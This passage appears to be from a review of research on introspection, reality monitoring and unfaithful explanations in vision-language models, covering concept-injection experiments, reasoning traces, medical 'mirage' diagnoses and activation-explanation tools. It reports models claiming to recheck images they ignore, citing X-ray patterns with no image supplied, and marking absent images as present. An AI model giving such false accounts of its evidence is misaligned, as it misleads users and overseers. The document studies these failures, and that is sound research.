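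Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected concepts at the visual tokens, using vectors computed from pictures. At layer 21, Gemma reported the concept as seen in 46.7% of trials and never reported an injection. A stronger random vector at the same place produced injection reports in 46% of trials, so the model can report a disturbance there when the disturbance has no recognisable content.

When an absent object was injected at the visual tokens of 108 photographs, 87% of Gemma's one-sentence captions mentioned it, compared with none without the injection. When Gemma was asked directly whether the object was there, the injection raised "yes" answers only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting an unrelated concept had a similar effect. Without any injection, LLaVA also invented objects in its captions and then denied that some of them were there.

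### Restoring the missing reports

If Gemma does not report a thought, it may have the concept available but answer "no", or it may treat the concept as part of the image. To tell these cases apart, the researchers built a "yes" direction. For half of the concepts, they supplied the model's reply up to "INJECTED:" and recorded the hidden state at layer 45. They then subtracted the average state in trials that leaned towards "no" from the average in trials that leaned towards "yes". All of these trials contained an injection.

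They added this direction while the model answered about the other half of the concepts. With the INJECTED field first, reports of an injection rose from zero to 80% and clean introspection rose to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The concept had evidently been available to the model. With Lindsey's introduction, reports rose to 39%, but clean introspection reached only 2.7%. The model still reported the concept as seen in 49% of trials. With the standard prompt, the direction mostly caused false alarms, which reached 83%. Because the direction can produce a "yes" when there is nothing to report, the evidence that the concept was available with the INJECTED field first comes from the correct names that followed the "yes".

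A second intervention tested when a visible object suppresses the report. The model received a picture of one object and an injection of another. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers replaced all 256 visual tokens with those from a gray image, so later token positions could get information about the real picture only before that layer.

| Replacement starts at | Clean introspection |
|---|---|
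| No replacement | 2.7% |
| Layer 5 | 32.7% |
| Layer 15 | 33.3% |
| Layers 25, 33 and 41 | 0.7–2.7% |

Replacing the visual tokens at layer 15 brought the report rate back almost to its level with a gray image, so the information the text positions had collected by then did not suppress the report. Replacing them at layer 25 was too late to have this effect. The suppressing information must therefore leave the visual tokens between layers 15 and 25, well before the concept enters at layer 37.

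After the late replacements, Gemma reported the injected concept as seen in 69 to 77% of trials, far more often than when the image was gray throughout. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the picture sets up a visual context early and the injection later supplies its content. That would explain why removing the picture at layer 25 makes the error worse, but they did not measure this context directly. The late replacements also create a combination that no real picture produces, in which text positions carry traces of an object but visual tokens do not.

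### Whether an injection just makes "yes" more likely

The first objection to all such experiments is that an injection may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that this general shift entirely explained Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at detection.

The usual control is to inject the same concepts while asking questions whose answer is plainly "no". Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers, and neither did Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues in Gemma on 100 such questions. A blog post, *Introspection or entropy?*, explains why this control can miss a shift toward "yes". In an invented example, the score for "yes" is 10 below the score for "no" when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, but only 3 below when it is asked about an injection. If an injection raises "yes" by 4 relative to "no"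 on both questions, the probability of "yes" stays under 1% for the first but rises from 5% to 73% for the second.

The post therefore compared the scores in 14 open models. On average, injections shifted the scores for the question about injected thoughts no more than those for the factual questions, though individual models differed widely in both directions. The shifts tended to bring the "yes" and "no" scores closer together, which also weakened correct "yes" answers. The post attributes detection to this general loss of certainty, or higher entropy. But a loss of certainty can at most make the two scores equal. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main result, which means the model always gave the higher-scoring answer. Something else must therefore have raised "yes" above "no" in the 44.7% of those trials where Gemma answered "yes".

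*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the same Gemma model without images, also injecting at layer 37. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, a vector and its opposite could not both cause it. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions caused detection. They also found internal features that support "no" by default and become less active after an injection. Returning these features to their usual level cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. These results count against a single "yes" direction but partly agree with the entropy account, in which an injection also weakens a "no".

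Other tests don't rely on yes-or-no answers. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and Llama picked out the right sentence up to 88% of the time. This may be easier than it sounds. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used nine sentences and found that a probe could identify the altered one 37.2% of the time in a network with random, untrained weights, compared with 11.1% by chance. An injection leaves a trace of its location even in an untrained model, so reporting that location does not require a general ability to inspect internal states.

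### Detection without identification

The second objection is that once the model has written that it detects a thought, the injected vector may supply the concept's name. The vector is usually still active while the model writes its answer, and it makes words for the concept more likely. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage.

The steering-only baseline addresses this objection, because Gemma rarely named the concept when the prompt did not ask about thoughts. But the comparison probably understates leakage, because a request for the first word that comes to mind invites associations, and the baseline rises from 3.3% to 15.3% when those count as matches. Leakage alone also does not explain the effect of the image. When Gemma reported an injection, it cleanly named the concept 78% of the time with a gray image but only 18% of the time with another object in view, although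 the same vector was active. The visible object may have supplied a competing word.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), Lederman and Mahowald tested detecting an injected concept separately from naming it in two much larger text models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported up to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whereas wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept if the models had partial access to its content.

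Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, so it does not depend on leakage. Qwen gave the correct name much less often when the injection was made from about the middle of the network onwards, which suggests that many of the correct names had come from leakage. In the VLM experiment, the vector stayed active throughout the answer, so leakage may account for part of Gemma's 34.7%.

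The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* is consistent with this. The test injected a concept, such as "oceans", and asked the model about either that concept or an unrelated one. No model was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the question named the injected concept. The post treats this as evidence against introspection, but a model that can detect a disturbance without identifying it would give the same result. Qwen3-VL-8B, which reported 61.3% of injections and named 3.3%, seems to be a visual example of such a model.

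Even detection is sometimes unreliable. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald have also withdrawn an earlier claim that their results showed direct access to internal states, because prompt length could explain the difference they had based it on.

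### How close this comes to reality monitoring

Reality monitoring requires a model to track where a concept came from as well as notice that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection and none of the ordinary trials. The model had no option to attribute the concept to the text, but it still failed to distinguish the two sources when a third answer allowed it to do so. Its reports seem to reflect an unusual state, regardless of the cause.

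VLMs can tell some sources of information apart. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 models a picture with a caption that did not match it and asked what the picture or the caption contained. The best models, including Gemma 3 12B, were almost perfect. But both sources were in the input, and a probe could tell image tokens from text tokens without error, whereas an injected concept has no token of its own to mark its source.

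Clinically, reality monitoring concerns things a person imagined, inferred or talked about. The model did not produce an injected "dog" in any of these ways, and only the experimenter's instructions make "thought" the right label for it. This matters most for injections at the visual tokens. The injected vectors come from pictures, so a model that reports seeing the object may be correctly describing the state of its visual tokens. Similarly, a person who reports a flash of light when a surgeon stimulates the visual cortex has not failed at reality monitoring.

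Injections at the answer positions are better evidence, since the concept arrives after the model has processed the picture. With these injections, Gemma often gave the right content but attributed it to the wrong source, as people do when they make reality-monitoring errors. The experiment shows that such an error can occur and can cause captions to mention objects that aren't in the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish that ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

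A closer test would use content that the model activates itself. In a side experiment, the same researchers told Gemma either to imagine an object or not to think about it while it wrote a fixed sentence about a picture of something else. For 95 to 99% of concepts, its hidden states in the later layers were closer to the concept when it was told to imagine the object than when it was told not to think about it. The researchers did not then ask Gemma which of the two objects had been in the picture.

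## Explanations and reasoning traces that the image does not support

A model that correctly calls a traffic light red may add that it noticed the glow of the top lamp, or that it checked the picture twice. These claims about how it reached the answer can be false even when the answer is correct. People make false claims of this kind too, and psychologists have mostly studied these claims separately from the false memories of patients such as HW.

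### Reports about causes

The best-known example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978. A patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw, while the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Asked to point to matching pictures, the patient chose a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking hemisphere had not seen. When the researchers asked about the choice, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

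The patient was right about the claw and the shovel, and wrong only about why the left hand had chosen the shovel. HW, by contrast, misstated a fact, the length of his marriage. The theories of strategic retrieval and temporal confusion explain how someone can get a fact wrong when the correct information is in memory. They explain little about the patient's answer, because the speaking hemisphere never had the information that caused the choice.

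The same distinction applies to models. If a probe can decode "red" from the visual tokens, that is evidence that the tokens encode the color, but it doesn't confirm the model's explanation that it answered "red" because the top lamp was lit. To test that explanation, a researcher would have to change which lamp is lit and check whether the answer changes.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people, too, often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments. People may instead explain a judgment using the context and their general beliefs about how such decisions are made. A year later, Smith and Miller objected that the evidence compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, and that group effects cannot establish what influenced any one person.

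Later experiments on "choice blindness" partly avoid this objection, because the researchers recorded each choice. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained a choice they had not made. But a 2021 study found that misleading feedback had more influence when a person's internal evidence for a decision was weak, so such reports are not pure invention. Ericsson and Simon also distinguished reporting information attended to during a task from explaining the reasons for a decision, which requires further inference.

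### Claims to have looked again

Models trained to reason at length often write sentences such as "Wait, let me check the figure again." *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models then use the picture. The researchers built 800 pairs of similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. After a model had reasoned about one picture, they swapped in the other, kept the reasoning, added a sentence about checking the figure, and let the model continue. They encoded the new picture from scratch, so the only remaining information about the old one was in the text.

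In one geometry problem, the first diagram marked an angle as 60°, and the model correctly worked out that another angle was also 60°. The second diagram marked the same angle as 50°, which makes the other angle 65°. After the sentence about checking, the model repeated its calculation using 60° instead of 50°.

The table shows how often two sizes of Qwen3-VL gave the correct answer for the second picture. For the last column, the researchers ended the model's reply and had a user ask it to check the image again.

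| Model | Second picture alone | Swap within the reply | Swap, then user request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B, reasoning | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B, standard | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B, reasoning | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

Shi and colleagues report a drop of 54.6 points for the largest reasoning model, using its accuracy on the first picture as the baseline. The drop is still 50.3 points when the baseline is its accuracy on the second picture. The last column shows that the model could read the second picture with its old reasoning still in the context.

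The paper attributes the failure to attention, because attention to the picture rose about twice as much after a user's request to check as after the model's own promise to do so, though it started lower before the request. In one layer of the largest reasoning model, the attention score rose from 0.65 to 2.85 after the request and from 1.35 to 2.41 after the promise. In another layer, the final scores were almost identical, at 1.21 and 1.20. The total amount of attention therefore seems to explain only part of the difference. Doubling the attention weights on the picture raised the smaller reasoning model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below the 67.5% it reached after a user's request. A request to check may also suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong, and a new turn gives it a natural place to start over.

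Pictures do not normally change while a model is answering, so it is usually sensible for the model to rely on values it has already written down. A person working from notes might also miss a changed angle. This defence is weaker for another test, in which the researchers substituted a completely unrelated picture. The largest reasoning model detected the change in 98.3% of cases after a user asked it to check, but in only 35.6% after writing that it would check, so that statement was often a poor guide to what it did next.

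### Diagnoses that depend on age and race

In medicine, a false account of the evidence can make a guess look like a finding. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole without attaching an image, which often produces mirages. Each prompt stated that there was one attachment, and most also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Each model received each of the 39 combinations of image type and patient description 100 times, for 11,700 requests in total.

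Claude always declined to diagnose the mole when the prompt didn't describe the patient. When the prompt added "I am a 65-year-old white man", it named melanoma 94% of the time. For the chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 43% of requests when the patient was a 32-year-old Black man and in 13% when the patient was a Black woman of the same age. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient, while Gemini nearly always declined.

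A model's explanation can combine a real influence on its answer with invented evidence. One of Claude's diagnoses read "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". Demographics plausibly influenced the answer, since changing the demographic description changed the diagnosis. But Claude could not have recognised a classic pattern, because it never received an X-ray.

Vohra notes that the experiment can't separate social bias from knowledge of how common diseases are in different groups. Melanoma, for example, is more common in older white men. But most moles are harmless, so that knowledge alone would not justify naming melanoma in nearly every reply. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined every request from the 65-year-old white man, but GPT-5.4's diagnoses hardly changed in a similar test.

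The replies had separate fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma replies, Claude noted in the reasoning that the image was missing, but still named the disease in the diagnosis field and marked an image as present. The required format may have encouraged this, although Claude could have left the diagnosis empty. A hospital system that read only the diagnosis field would miss the warning in the reasoning.

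Hiding the relevant part of an image can have a similar effect to leaving out the image entirely. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers masked the lesion in 200 skin images, and the model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases. It defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, with generic explanations. The researchers suggest having the model describe the lesion before diagnosing it. A doctor could then check the description, but the diagnosis might still not depend on it.

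How firmly a model defends its diagnosis also does not show whether the image supports it. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested one model on 60 Italian exam questions, with the real images and with blank ones, then challenged its answers. A made-up consensus against the model changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. A vague expression of doubt changed 62.5% with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. Under this challenge, the model defended its answers, if anything, slightly more firmly without the real image.

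### Right answers, wrong answers and true descriptions

A model can give a correct answer and a false explanation of how it got there. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of its internal features found that the model combined features that approximated the sum, by adding something near 36 to something near 60, with features that added more exactly. When asked for its method, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues treat such accounts as incomplete rather than false, but this one was also false if the model carried no digit.

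In the Italian exam, GPT-5-mini correctly identified electrodes and justified its answer by citing features of a chest X-ray, but the image was blank. The stated reason was therefore false, and researchers do not know how the model reached the answer.

In the geometry problem, the reasoning is coherent but the answer is wrong because every step follows from an incorrect angle of 60°. A reader with the diagram can find this error by checking the angle, but neither the diagram nor the arithmetic would reveal that a model had misreported how it added two numbers.

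Cases in which a model describes an image correctly but frames it falsely are harder to find, but *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports one. The study used black-and-white drawings in which part of each object was coloured. Five models had to name the object's colour and state how much of an object must be a given colour to count as that colour. In one reply, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50% and correctly noted that the apple was "predominantly white", but answered "red" despite its own rule. It broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical colour, although it could estimate the coloured share accurately when asked.

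Nemitz and colleagues are generous to people when they conclude that people, unlike models, follow their own rules. Participants who stated a rule at the start set the threshold at 60% on average, but they began to name the colour at about 33%. The researchers attribute this gap to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. But the earlier work they cite found overestimates of 10 to 20%, which would explain only part of the gap.

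Comparing objects to abstract shapes provides more convincing evidence. When objects and shapes had similar amounts of colour, the models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects in their typical colours than for shapes. People showed no clear difference. Knowing an object's usual colour therefore seems to make models, but not people, less likely to follow their rules.

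### Which parts of a trace affect the answer

A good explanation should mention the evidence that influenced the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests this by using an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each of about 5,300 examples. Eight models answered the same question about both versions, and the researchers measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

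$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left|p_k^{\text{original}}-p_k^{\text{edited}}\right|$$

If removing the backpack lowers the probability of "hiker" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises "commuter" from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift is 0.3. The researchers then calculated the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentioned the removed object. A correlation of zero would mean mentions were unrelated to the object's influence.

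When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the average correlations on the two datasets were 0.303 and 0.264. When they reasoned first, the correlations were 0.200 and 0.129. This is surprising, because only reasoning that comes before the answer can affect it. However, noise may have lowered the reasoning-first correlations, even if the explanations were just as accurate. In a control with Qwen3.5-9B, the editor redrew the picture without removing anything. The average shift was 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first. When an object was removed, the shifts were 0.096 and 0.138. More than half of the shift with reasoning first could therefore come from something other than the removal, such as small differences in the reasoning text.

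The higher correlations are also weak evidence that models can report on their own processing, because anyone who sees the picture and the question can often guess which objects matter. A useful control would have a different model write the explanations and check whether they predict the shifts equally well.

There is better evidence that some traces carry part of the computation. Whatever a model writes remains in its context, so it can use a number from one step in the next. In Shi and colleagues' swap test, the largest reasoning model answered correctly for the new picture 67.5% of the time on average when they kept only the first quarter of its text. With three quarters of the text, accuracy fell to about 41%, and with all of it to 34.1%. Accuracy fell because the reasoning clearly influenced the answer but described the original picture. A trace can therefore reveal why a model gave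 an answer even when it describes the image incorrectly.

Studies of text models also suggest that the importance of written steps varies. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, cites one that found some steps essential and others decorative. Another found that the trace had more influence on problems that need more computation, and in models trained to reason. For models that generate images while they reason, *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports that disrupting the intermediate text lowered performance moderately, and that disrupting the intermediate images lowered it much more. Reading only the text would therefore miss the more important part of these models' traces.

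*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) proposes testing models that reason in text by removing one step at a time from a correct trace and counting how often the answer becomes wrong. A wrong answer shows that the step mattered, but a right answer doesn't rule out that the model used the step originally, because it may have worked out the missing information again from the image and the other steps. If a step is altered instead of removed, the model may follow the new version because it defers to whatever is in the text, not because it relied on its own version of that step. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tries to control for this in medical models.

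### Turning activations into text

If a model's own explanation is unreliable, researchers can try to get one from its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool for this from two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state h and describes it in a few short pieces of English. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original hidden state. Training rewards descriptions that make the estimate accurate, measured by the share of variance they recover:

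$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the description was no more useful than always guessing the average. Šekrst and Geld report that the tool scored about 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

Šekrst and Geld argue in their October 2026 paper that this score rewards descriptions that identify a hidden state, whether or not they explain what it does. Suppose a researcher used the tool on a VLM and got the description "the lamp is red, and the model is ignoring this because it expects green". The words "the lamp is red" might be enough to reconstruct the hidden state. If so, the claim about ignoring the colour would add nothing to the score, and a false claim in its place could score just as well.

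*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work by Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. The tool's descriptions identified the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying what those states contained.

The reconstruction score favors true descriptions to some extent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. They did not test claims about the model's own processing, which are the claims that concern Šekrst and Geld. Šekrst and Geld's argument therefore identifies a gap in the test, but it doesn't show how often such claims are false.

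The tool can also confabulate, because the verbalizer is a full language model and can add plausible details that the hidden state does not contain. Its training also begins with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which are only a stand-in for what the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented details continued at a steady rate during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that they increased in three other model families. A different training method, which accounts for the range of hidden states that could fit a description, slowed the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training can make the tool worse at some of its intended auditing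 tasks.

False claims are hard to count because nobody has a complete list of what a hidden state contains. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore uses "implausible" rather than "false" for a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) avoids the problem by using stories built from templates, so the researchers know what each hidden state should contain.

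Šekrst and Geld suggest testing an explanation by editing it, a method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used on a model that was writing a rhyme. The tool's description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", made a reconstruction from each version, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. For the traffic light, a researcher could remove the claim that the model is ignoring the colour. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the score would not support that claim. If it changed, steering with the difference would test whether the change could make the model answer "red". As with El-Shangiti and colleagues' steering of counts, success would not prove that the model had been ignoring the colour.
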